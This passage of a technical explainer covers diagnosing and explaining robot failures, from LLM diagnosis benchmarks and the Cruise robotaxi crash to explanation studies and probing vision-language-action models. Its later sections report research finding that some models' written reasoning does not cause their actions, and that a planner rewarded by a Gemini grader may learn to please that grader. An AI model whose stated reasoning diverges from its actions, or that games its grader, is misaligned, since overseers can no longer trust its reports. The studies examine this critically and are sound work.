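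Six models answered a balanced set of 3,000 questions. Answers about causes and remedies could earn full, half or no credit, and GPT-5.1 scored highest on this skill with 21.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on the other three skills but came fourth on this one with 15.9%, so reading signals well does not guarantee a good diagnosis.

GPT-5.1 did best on faults that show up sharply in the data, scoring 67% on collisions with rigid objects. It scored zero on missing screws and on "gripper release during motion", the fault closest to a dropped bracket. It recognised only 14% of healthy recordings as healthy. When asked to correct a wrong setting, such as a payload entered as 0 kilograms instead of 1.5, it tended to list eight to twelve general suggestions, so a technician who followed them all would change up to a dozen things at once.

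The signals do contain much of the missing information. On a sample of 60 questions, a robotics expert who could use any tool except a language model scored 96% on reading the robot's state, compared with 71% for the best model, and 98% on predicting the effects of events, compared with 66%. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, the expert scored 63% and did not beat the models.

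All six models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a model could do in a plant today. The benchmark is easier than diagnosing faults in a real factory in one way, because each fault is sudden and comes from a list of 27, while real faults often develop slowly and in combination. It may be too hard in another way, because the correct remedies come from manufacturers' manuals and experts, and a model may lose marks because it has never seen the manual.

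### How failures shift after each repair

Even after a correct diagnosis, a robot can still fail almost as often in the same place. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated household robot that drives between work areas and handles objects. Its learned policy succeeded at 80% of single tasks, but only 19 of 100 attempts at longer tasks of 2 to 15 steps succeeded. If each step had failed independently 20% of the time, about 41 attempts should have succeeded, which suggests much of the trouble lay in planning and in the handover from one step to the next.

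The researchers traced each of the 81 failures to the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. An AI model suggested causes and people checked them. When three reviewers independently labelled 30 of the failures, they all agreed on 26. The team then added four fixes, one at a time, without changing the policy:

- Summaries of demonstrations, to guide the planning, raised the number of successes from 19 to 25.
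- A searchable memory of earlier camera images raised it to 29.
- A check that the robot had parked within reach of the object, with a correction if it hadn't, raised it to 40.
- A small correction to the position of the hand raised it to 47.

| Outcome of 100 attempts | Before | After all four fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 19 | 47 |
| Planning failure | 17 | 1 |
| Driving or parking failure | 21 | 5 |
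| Handling failure | 43 | 47 |

Handling failures went up even though one of the fixes was aimed at them. Nine of the original 43 handling failures became successes, but 12 attempts that had failed at planning or parking now got far enough to fail at handling, and one attempt that had previously succeeded now failed at handling too.

The corrections also tested the diagnosis. The parking correction turned 15 failures into successes, and the reviewers had blamed driving or parking for 11 of those failures. The hand correction did the same for ten failures, nine of which the reviewers had blamed on handling. Only the parking correction had an effect clearly larger than chance on its own, but the two together clearly improved the results, including in new scenes, where successes rose from 18 to 49 in 100.

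The bracket cell could show the same pattern. Suppose the arm drops 100 of 1,000 brackets and misplaces nine of the 900 that reach the fixture. After the repair, all 1,000 reach the fixture and the arm misplaces ten. The count has risen, but the rate is still 1%, so the new fitting has not made the arm more likely to misplace a bracket. Technicians should therefore divide the number of failures at each step by the number of brackets that reach it.

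### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical root cause. The law firm Quinn Emanuel attached Exponent's analysis to its January 2024 report, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timings from both. In this table, zero is the moment the taxi hit her.

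| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The taxi's software has classified her as a person, but it does not consider that she and the Nissan might collide |
| −2.0 s | The software loses track of her, and from then until −0.3 s it recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane while the taxi is still 6.55 metres from the point of impact. This is the last moment at which braking could avoid her |
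| −0.25 s | The taxi begins to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| 3.8 s | The traction control reacts, because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 s | The left rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others, which triggers a stop |
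| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi moved off because of two errors. By the time of the impact, the collision software's estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong, partly because the taxi's body blocked much of its laser sensors' view of her. The software therefore registered a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by stopping in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place and drove on.

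Exponent calls the wrong collision type the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If a root cause is a fault whose removal would have prevented the failure, both probably qualify. Koopman points to the broader weakness that the taxi could start moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote assistant had looked at the scene. Requiring a person's approval before the taxi moves after a suspected collision with a pedestrian would have protected against both errors and others that nobody has found yet.

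Exponent also ruled out the software's intermittent recognition of the pedestrian as a cause of the dragging. It concluded that these lapses had not affected the response, because after a collision the software treats everything that isn't a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

Several records established the sequence of events. Camera images show where the pedestrian was, and tracking data show where the software estimated she was. A wide-angle camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi's final stop, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact. Wheel-speed data show that the taxi stopped when it did because it had detected a wheel turning oddly, not a person. Without that detection, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The public copy of Exponent's analysis leaves out confidential business information,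 so outsiders can't fully check why the position estimate was wrong.

The two analyses differ more over the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman notes that the taxi had time to stop if it had reacted as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. Both can be right, because Exponent compared the taxi with a human driver and Koopman compared it with what its brakes allowed. An investigator has to decide which failure to explain before looking for when it began.

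The first hours also show the danger of working from a partial record. Staff initially had a 14-second clip that ended before the taxi moved off again. The full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Quinn Emanuel found that the system notified nobody until 6:28, when the rest of the data had finished uploading. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying in part that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Recordings saved in a factory should also run until well after the robot has come to rest.

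### The last flight of Ingenuity

NASA's engineers had far less evidence when their Mars helicopter Ingenuity lost contact near the end of its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024. They had the data it sent during the flight and the photographs it took afterwards, but they could not inspect the wreck or repeat the flight.

Ingenuity navigated by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. The flight data showed that, about 20 seconds after take-off, the system could no longer find enough features over smooth sand ripples. Photographs showed broken rotor blades. In December 2024, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company AeroVironment described the most likely sequence of events. Without good navigation data, the helicopter touched down while moving sideways too fast, hit the slope of a ripple and tipped, and the sudden rotation snapped the blades. The records directly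 support the navigation failure and the broken blades, but the engineers had to infer how the helicopter landed, and they acknowledged that other sequences would also fit the data.

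## Explaining the failure to the person who must fix it

The technician who traces the dropped brackets to a leaking air fitting may go home before the replacement fitting arrives. Whoever takes over needs an explanation of the failure, and so does the operator who decides whether to restart the arm. Software can also write a first explanation from the log seconds after a drop, before anyone has investigated.

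### What a usable explanation contains

A usable explanation covers what failed, why it failed, what the robot's software registered at the time, and what to do next. What the software registered is the easiest part to forget. In the latest drop, the grip switch was still closed when the fast part of the lift began, so the program treated the bracket as securely held even though the grip force had already fallen too low.

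A poor explanation of the drop might read:

> Lift failed because the bracket was not held. Check the gripper.

This is true, but the technician can already see the bracket on the floor, and "the gripper" could mean the fingers, the switch, the force sensor or the hose. A good explanation uses readings from the failed cycle:

> The arm dropped a bracket 1.5 seconds after the fingers closed. The controller commanded 25 newtons per finger, but the measured force fell to 17 before the fast part of the lift, which needs 18.5. The bracket had its normal weight. The program carried on because the grip switch was still closed. Possible causes are a leak near the gripper, low pressure in the shared air line or a faulty force sensor, but the log data don't show which one is responsible. The next step is to lock out the cell, fit pressure gauges at the wall outlet and the gripper, then leave the cell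 and repeat the lift.

The second version also points to a weakness in the program, which checks the switch but not the force.

It deliberately leaves three causes open. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) gives a reason to do this, based on 386 blocked attempts by a two-handed robot using a tool. Some failed because of bad timing, some because the robot pushed too gently, and some for both reasons. When the diagnosis named a single cause, the robot's corrections rescued 211 attempts within two tries. When the robot instead tried the correction that matched a simpler check, and then both corrections if that failed, it rescued 297, as many as when it knew the true cause.

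A technician, an operator and a bystander have different decisions to make, so they need different explanations.

| Person | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Which part to test or replace | The full text above, with the force graph and the video |
| Operator | Whether to restart the arm, and whom to call | "The arm dropped a bracket because its grip was too weak. Do not restart it. Call maintenance." |
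| Bystander | Where it is safe to stand | "Robot under repair. It may move without warning. Stay behind the fence." |

Even people with the same job can differ in how often they want explanations. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports that operators at two plants mainly wanted short written explanations. At one plant they wanted them often, and at the other probably only when production went wrong.

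### HEXAR: a separate explainer for each module

A method that explains a bad plan well may be poor at explaining a blocked wheel. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each software module of a home robot its own explainer.

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads filtered logs, with a list of example faults to guide it |
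| Asking a person for help | A causal model searches for a change that would have led to success |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking |
| Pizza recommendation | A program ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice |

A selector passes each question to one explainer. If it finds a failed step or an invalid plan, it picks the explainer for the module responsible. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question's wording.

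To test the system, the researchers set up 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a robot still plugged into its charger. They ran each with three versions of the instruction and recorded the 60 runs. They asked three questions about each run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones, which gave 180 explanations per method.

HEXAR was compared with two alternatives. In one, a single language model received all the same logs and values. In the other, all five explainers answered every question and a language model merged their answers.

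| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause with no false statement | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The merged answers show why the selector matters. They usually included the right cause, but explainers for modules that had worked normally added faults that did not exist. When the robot could not move because it was charging, the merged answer gave that reason but also wrongly listed the plan as a cause. A technician who believed both would look for a fault in the plan.

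Three of the paper's co-authors judged the explanations independently, without knowing which method had produced each one, and disagreed on only about 1% of them. This makes favouritism unlikely, but the judges knew the robot and the true cause of each failure, so their labels don't show whether a technician would have understood the explanation or repaired anything with it. The language model in all three systems was also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so a leading model of late 2026 might narrow the gap.

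The bracket arm would be a harder case. Its "lift" step fails because of a fault in the air supply, but a selector like this one would choose the explainer for lifting. HEXAR's design lets one explainer call another, but Love and colleagues acknowledge that their test included few such dependencies. The selector chose correctly for 179 of the 180 questions, but it would probably do worse in a cell where faults spread from one module to the next.

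### Why this path and not that one?

Technicians also ask about movements that succeed but look wrong. A contrastive explanation answers these questions by comparing what the robot did with what the technician expected. Software can read some of these answers from a behaviour tree, but the tree does not contain the geometry of a path.

Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, describe how a planner can answer "Why path A and not path B?" The planner looks for the path ξ with the lowest cost C[ξ] that satisfies constraints such as avoiding collisions. The user draws the expected path B by setting a few positions along it. If B breaks a constraint, the software looks for a similar path that doesn't, by minimising

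C[ξ] + α Σ ‖ξ(t) − ξ_B(t)‖²

subject to all the constraints. The sum measures the distance from B at each step, and a larger α keeps the result closer to B. The software then compares the cost of this new path with the cost of A.

Suppose the technician expects the bracket arm to swing around the right of the fixture, but it swings around the left on a path with a cost of 12. The expected path would hit the open clamp, and the nearest path that clears the clamp has a cost of 14. The arm went left because that path had the lower cost, so moving the clamp might make it go right. If the clear path on the right had a cost of 11, the planner would have missed a better path, and the technician should check the planner's settings instead.

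If the planner finds no path, the software can drop constraints and solve the problem again. In one example, a simulated robot could not reach a tap. The explanation was that the robot would succeed if the speed limit were removed and the target were moved 15 centimetres. Because the method tries every combination of constraints, it has to solve eight problems for three constraints and 1,024 for ten.

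The planner's search can also explain a robot's path. Another simulated robot went around one side of a table because its planner had only 10 seconds to search. With about 30 seconds, it would have found the route on the other side. An arm that replays taught points has no planner, so it follows a path because somebody taught it that path.

Brandão and colleagues showed four such explanations to 29 roboticists with at least a year's experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each, compared with a neutral 4 for the failure explanations from planners they already used. The scores are hard to compare because the roboticists rated the new explanations on prepared examples and their existing planners on years of ordinary work. Several wanted to see where the robot could reach, or to know why the other path took longer to find.

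For *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues also questioned 29 experts, possibly the same people, only one of whom worked in industry. The experts mostly blamed the algorithm when asked why planners fail, but when asked which explanations would be useful, they more often described the surroundings, such as an object that was too close. For a technician, "the clamp is 2 centimetres too close" is more useful than one of the planner's real messages, which gave the cause as the "basin of attraction of an infeasible local minimum".

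### Which explanations helped people find the fault

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested explanations on people without robotics training. They recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first round, to keep out experts. The remaining 70 watched a simulated robot fail to move objects from a kitchen table to a counter. For each failure, they had to identify the cause and choose a solution. They did this six times without help, then 12 times with one of the following, which here describe a hidden object:

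- no explanation;
- the failed action: "Robot could not find the object";
- the failed action and its reason: the object was hidden from view;
- the last successful action and the failed one: the robot had finished scanning but could not find the object;
- the last successful action, the failed one and the reason.

People who received a reason improved most. The paper's test statistics imply that they improved at identifying causes by about 1.2 standard deviations more than people who got no explanation, and by about 0.8 more than people who learned only which actions had succeeded or failed. At choosing a solution, they improved by about one standard deviation more than people who got no explanation. These are large effects, but each group had only 13 to 15 people. Including the last successful action also helped people identify causes. Das and colleagues recommend giving both the reason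 and the last successful action, especially for faults that nobody can see from outside, such as the bracket arm's.

In a second study with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations. The explanations clearly helped people identify causes, but their benefit for choosing solutions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). They did about as well as the handwritten ones, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to rule out a real difference.

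An explanation can also come before the failure. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot putting a screw into a kit of gearbox parts. Each person saw three failures. In one, the robot reported only that it could not complete the task. In another, it said afterwards which action had failed and why, for example "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect ...". In the third, it checked its assumptions as it worked and warned of the problem as soon as one proved false.

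| Failure | Correct cause with no explanation | With an explanation afterwards | With an early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Kit tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The warnings did much better, but they also gave the cause, while the later explanations gave only the failed action. Das and colleagues had already found that adding a reason helps after a failure, so the warnings' content, rather than their early timing, could account for much of the gain. Separating the two effects would require testing a late explanation that gives the cause and an early warning that doesn't.

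Early warnings can prevent the failure. If the bracket arm's software checked the grip force before the fast part of the lift, the arm could lower the bracket back into the tray. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, add an estimate of the chance of success. In one simulated run, the software estimated a chance of about 5%, and calculated that it would be 75% if the blocks were in a position the robot could grip. They have not tested these explanations on users. An assumption named "setup_grippable" would also need a clearer label in a workshop.

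### What the studies measured

Several studies measured how people felt about the robot but not whether they could find the fault. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) had people watch a simulated squad of soldiers with a small robot while looking for targets. The robot sometimes made mistakes, and in some trials it shared more of its reasoning. Neither the mistakes nor the extra reasoning changed how many targets people detected, their workload or their awareness of the situation, but the mistakes reduced trust.

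The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) adds that people who had seen the robot make a mistake continued to rate it as less reliable, however much of its reasoning it shared. Their ratings recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes. The laboratory's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The robot always gave some reasons for its actions, so the study compared more explanation with less.

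A later online experiment, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), found that perceived reliability recovered quickly once the robot succeeded again, even without an apology or explanation. Both results suggest that good performance improves a robot's reputation more than good explanations do. Neither shows whether an explanation would help somebody repair the robot.

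The same limit applies to studies of what people prefer. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), 63.9% of users wanted a medical robot to tell them in words what had gone wrong when it failed to fetch an item. In Ngo's in-person study, *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation* (2024), people preferred speech to gestures or projected images and judged it closer to how a human would explain. Spoken explanations may suit an operator, but a technician needs to be able to reread the numbers.

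| Study | Participants | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 70 non-experts, then 41 | Identifying the cause and choosing a solution |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | 186 people online | Identifying the cause, trust and preference |
| Wright and colleagues | Observers of a simulated squad | Trust, perceived reliability and a separate search for targets |
| Brandão and colleagues | 29 roboticists | Satisfaction |
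| Ngo | People in a laboratory | Preference and perception |

No working technician repaired a robot in any of these studies. Das and colleagues came closest by asking participants for a solution, but the participants picked it on a screen, and each failure had only one cause and one remedy.

Factory inspection provides better evidence. In *Explainable AI improves task performance*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers at an electronics factory make 9,600 judgements about whether products were defective, with help from an AI system. When the system also highlighted the part of the image behind its verdict, the workers' median error rate was a fifth of the rate with the verdict alone. This shows that explanations can help skilled staff at real work, but workers can check a highlighted scratch much more easily than a claim about air pressure.

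### When a fluent explanation is false

An explanation can make people trust a robot more even if it is false. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how people's trust changed after a robot failed to deliver something. People with high trust kept it with a probability of 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility, 0.83 if it gave a short explanation and 0.74 if it gave a long one. A plant that chose explanations by how well they preserved trust might choose denial, which would give the technician no information about what to repair.

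People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and pay less attention to its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a review, cites an experiment that found this effect. When the AI was wrong, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* found that the AI's highlights sped up inspection in a simulated chocolate factory, but their effect on errors depended heavily on whether the AI and its highlights were accurate.

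Language models make the problem worse because their explanations are equally well written whether they are right or wrong. In the HEXAR test, more than a quarter of the single language model's explanations contained a false statement. If a learned policy generates explanations of its own movements, those explanations need separate checks because they may not match what the network computed.

Some ways of writing an explanation make errors easier to catch. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers that cited sources or contained visible inconsistencies. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which evidence for other possible answers also reduced overreliance. For the bracket arm, each claim should link to the log entry behind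 it, and the other possible causes should appear beside the most likely one. If the explanation gives a heavy bracket as the cause but the linked reading is 0.5 kilograms, the technician can see the contradiction.

### A test that a workplace can run

A plant that stages faults to check a robot's diagnosis can also time the repairs to find out whether explanations help its own technicians. The proposal below takes its forced faults from HEXAR and its comparison with and without explanations from Das and colleagues.

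1. **Prepare six cases.** Someone who won't take part lowers the air pressure, loads heavier brackets, oils some brackets, reduces the grip setting or makes the force sensor read low. In the sixth case nothing is wrong and the arm is only waiting for the fixture.
2. **Divide the cases.** Each technician handles all six, three with the software's explanation and three with only the usual alarm and log. Across the group, every case should appear equally often with and without an explanation, and in a different order.
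3. **Time each repair.** The clock stops when the technician has corrected the real fault and the arm has completed 20 good lifts, or after 45 minutes. Unfinished repairs stay in the results, because leaving them out would hide the worst explanations.
4. **Count wrong repairs.** These include every unnecessary replacement or change of setting, even if the arm then works.

*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) points out that wrong repairs can damage a machine and make the right repair harder, so the plant should count them separately. It should also record how often people enter the cell. Normal lockout/tagout rules apply throughout.

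With eight technicians, the test involves 48 repairs and at most 36 hours of work on the arm. If explanations made no difference, each technician would be equally likely to be faster with or without them. The chance that at least seven of the eight would be faster with explanations would then be 9 in 256, or 3.5%, so that result would be fairly good evidence that explanations help.

A few of the explanations should be false, to measure how much harm a wrong one does. The organisers should warn the technicians that this may happen, and no false explanation should ever concern whether the arm is safe to approach. Suppose that a correct explanation saves ten minutes and a false one wastes 30. The explanations save time overall only if the share that is correct, p, satisfies

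10p > 30(1 − p),

which means p must be above 75%. At HEXAR's 93%, the average saving would be about seven minutes per repair. At the single language model's 66%, technicians would lose nearly four minutes per repair and would be better off with only the log.

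## Checking robots that are run by learned models

When a robot arm running an ordinary program drops a bracket, technicians can link each claim in their explanation to a log entry, because the log records the air pressure, grip force and program step by name. If a vision-language-action model (VLA) runs the arm, the log can still record forces and images, but it doesn't show why the arm moved as it did. Engineers can look for the reason in the plan that some VLAs write before moving the arm, or in the numbers that every VLA computes internally.

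### From camera images to movement

A VLA first converts small patches of the camera images and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers called tokens. Many models add readings from the joints and gripper. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes information between tokens. After a few layers, the token for one patch of the tray may also carry information about the word "bracket". The intermediate numbers these layers produce are called activations.

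*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main ways VLAs turn activations into movement. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, predicts each action as seven tokens, one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Each token has 256 possible values. Other models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, have a separate part called an action expert, which uses flow matching to produce a short sequence of smooth movements.

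Flow matching starts with random numbers and shifts them step by step until they form a movement. During training, engineers mix a demonstrated movement x₁ with random noise x₀:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

The network takes the mixture, the images and the instruction as input, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, x₁ − x₀. If the noise for one joint is 0.8 and the demonstrated command is 0.2, the direction is −0.6, and ten steps, each a tenth of that, take the value from 0.8 to 0.2. A working arm has no demonstration to use, so the steps follow the direction the network predicts.

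A model that starts from different random numbers can produce a different movement from the same images. The log should also keep these numbers, because a replay without them may not reproduce the decision.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no program to read. Even the command to close the robot's fingers is only one number in the model's output. Engineers can inspect a conventional robot's control models directly, but when a VLA fails, there has been no principled way to find out why other than watching what it does, as Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*.

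### Plans that match the action

A reasoning VLA alternates between text and movement. Before a movement, the bracket arm might output, "The bracket is in the gripper. Now I need to place it in the fixture." Such a plan is faithful if it causes the action, so that a different plan would have led to a movement matching that plan instead. A plan can also match the action without causing it, just as a passenger can correctly announce every turn a driver makes.

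Whether a written plan controls the robot's arm matters for legal compliance as well as for repair. The EU Machinery Regulation requires some machines to communicate what they are going to do and why. The reason given in a written plan may be false if the plan doesn't control the arm, even though providing one looks like an easy way to comply.

In October 2025, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, presented a way to make actions match the plan while the robot is running. After the policy writes a plan, the method

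1. samples ten possible action sequences from the policy;
2. simulates the outcome of each one;
3. shows a vision-language model, GPT-4o, the starting image, the predicted final image and the plan, and asks whether the outcome fulfils the plan;
4. carries out the first sequence that passes.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on a tabletop. On familiar tasks, the plans were usually right, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the policy might write that it needed the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. With the check, it succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. It also did better than the alternatives on new combinations of known tasks, by up to 15%. When the camera viewpoint and background changed, it succeeded only 45% of the time, which was still the best result of the four methods compared.

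The study measures whether the outcome matches the plan, but not whether the plan caused the action. Suppose a policy's written plan has no effect on its actions, and it reaches for one of two objects at random. The chance that at least one of ten samples reaches for the planned object is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the check would make even this policy look faithful to its plan.

The method also depends on an accurate simulation. Wu and colleagues' robot worked in a simulator, and their method used copies of that simulator. A real cell would need a digital twin or a learned model of its surroundings. If the digital twin of the bracket cell left out the oil on a bracket, a lift could pass the check and the robot could still drop the bracket.

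### Training for consistent reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy selects its action. The paper's planner, which drives a car, writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "yield", then produces a path.

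A second model, called Pinocchio, was trained to check five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to decision, decision to path, and justification to path. The planner was then trained with Pinocchio's outputs as a reward, alongside a reward for accurate paths.

On about 20,000 unfamiliar driving scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a planner trained only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert. But the path error was about 4% higher than with training for accuracy alone.

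The researchers edited rare hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes and report that their planner was 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo 1.5, an existing driving model. The planner's reasoning and path both responded properly, and for matching reasons, in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo, so the difference could easily be chance. The planner's reasoning responded properly in 18.2% of scenes. Its path did so in 31.8%, but usually without proper reasoning to match.

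Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A network could compute the path directly from the images and separately write an explanation that matches it. Google's Gemini model supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and also graded the results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. The tests were open-loop, so the planned path never changed what the cameras recorded next.

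### Changing the text to see whether the action changes

A more direct test edits the plan, keeps the images the same and compares the movements. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They reversed decisions, replaced them with decisions from other scenes or deleted the text. Since any change of wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

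effect of meaning = change after the edit − change after the paraphrase.

An engineer could run the same test on the bracket arm. Suppose that replacing "place the bracket in fixture A" with "place the bracket in fixture B" moves the planned path by 12 millimetres, a paraphrase moves it by 9, and blanking the cameras moves it by 150. The change in meaning accounts for only 3 of the 12 millimetres, a fiftieth of the effect of blanking the cameras, so the arm will go to fixture A regardless of the plan's wording.

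Manalu and colleagues found that changes in meaning generally had small effects in all four models compared with blanking the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result. Plans for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration led to nearly identical paths as long as the model also had camera images or the car's recent motion. The paper calls such reasoning "functionally decorative".

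Reasoning affects actions in some models. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict, while a policy is still writing its reasoning, whether that reasoning will be correct. If the model predicts that it won't be, the method steers the policy's choice of words. The researchers then measured whether better reasoning led to better actions.

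| | Alpamayo 1.5, driving | DeepThinkVLA, handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning before | 75.9% | 69.3% of claims about what the gripper holds |
| Correct reasoning after | 90.0% | 90.2% of those claims |
| Effect on behaviour | 30.4% lower collision rate in the 300 hardest of 888 simulated clips | Success largely unchanged in 1,509 simulated runs |

In one example, DeepThinkVLA generated text saying that the robot was grasping a box of cream cheese when it was still approaching the box. Correcting the text barely changed the robot's movement. If a robot dropped a bracket and a similar log read "the bracket is in the gripper", a technician could correctly conclude that the text was wrong, but not that the error had caused the drop.

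Alpamayo 1.5 was also one of the four models in which Manalu and colleagues found only a weak link between the reasoning text and the path. This is compatible with Karnik and colleagues' result, because a small average effect on the path can still prevent some collisions. Karnik and colleagues' corrections also agreed with the images, whereas many of Manalu and colleagues' edits contradicted them, so Alpamayo may follow its text mainly when the cameras support it. A plant can't assume that one model's reasoning is faithful because another's is, and should ask the supplier for an editing test on the exact model it is buying.

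### Reading activations with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates one property of the robot or its movement from the network's activations. If x is a list of activations, the estimate is

ŷ = W · x + b,

where W is a list of weights and b is a constant. Engineers record the activations during many runs, together with the true value of the property, such as the height of the hand. They then choose W and b to make the estimates as accurate as possible, and test the probe on data they had set aside.

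Buurmeijer and colleagues define a feature as any measurable attribute of the robot's output or behaviour. A feature is observable at a layer if the same formula gives its value from the activations for every input. It is controllable to a target range if the same rule for changing the activations brings it into that range for every input. These are ideals, and the researchers measured how closely real models approach them. Controllability here refers to changing a network's internal numbers, not to whether a person can stop the arm.

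In tests on OpenVLA, π0.5 and two related models, probes recovered the position of the robot's hand well, explaining 81% to 100% of its variation, and were almost always right about whether the gripper was open. They were less accurate about the movement the model was about to command, especially with data from real robots. Knowing the upcoming movement is more useful, because the arm's own sensors already measure its position.

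Probes can also estimate how far a task has progressed. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) reports better estimates from a VLA's activations than from the activations of models trained only on images and text. It attributes the difference to training on robot actions.

### The smallest change that shifts the reading

A probe's weights also show how to change its reading. Take a probe with only two activations and weights (3, 4), whose reading has to rise by 5. Adding u₁ to one activation and u₂ to the other raises the reading by 3u₁ + 4u₂. Changing only the first activation would take 1.67, and changing only the second would take 1.25. The smallest change in total follows the direction of the weights:

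u = 5 × (3, 4) / (3² + 4²) = (0.6, 0.8).

This change raises the reading by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and its length is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. No shorter change would raise the reading by as much. The change should be small because the same activations carry other information the policy needs for its task.

Buurmeijer and colleagues apply the same formula to much longer lists of activations, but they aim for a range instead of a single value. Suppose the reading is the height of a lift in centimetres and the target is 7 to 9. A reading of 2 has to rise by 5, so the method adds (0.6, 0.8). A reading of 8 needs no change. A reading of 12 has to fall by 3, so the method adds (−0.36, −0.48). The method recalculates the change each time the model computes new movements and adds it to every token. Changing every token equally is the smallest change that shifts their average by the required amount.

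The researchers compared this steering with the unmodified π0.5 and with a more explicit instruction. The wine bottle test used 100 simulated runs, and the other tests used 50 runs per method on a real arm.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Explicit instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
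| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

An older steering method, which overwrites activations without a probe, did better than the instruction in the two choice tests but worse in the two grasping tests. The new method added about 1% to the computing time.

These are good results for such a simple formula, but the researchers emphasise that they do not guarantee safety. The mathematics ensures that the probe's reading enters the target range, but the robot's behaviour may still fall outside it. About a quarter of the mug grasps were still wrong. Even after 50 correct choices out of 50, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

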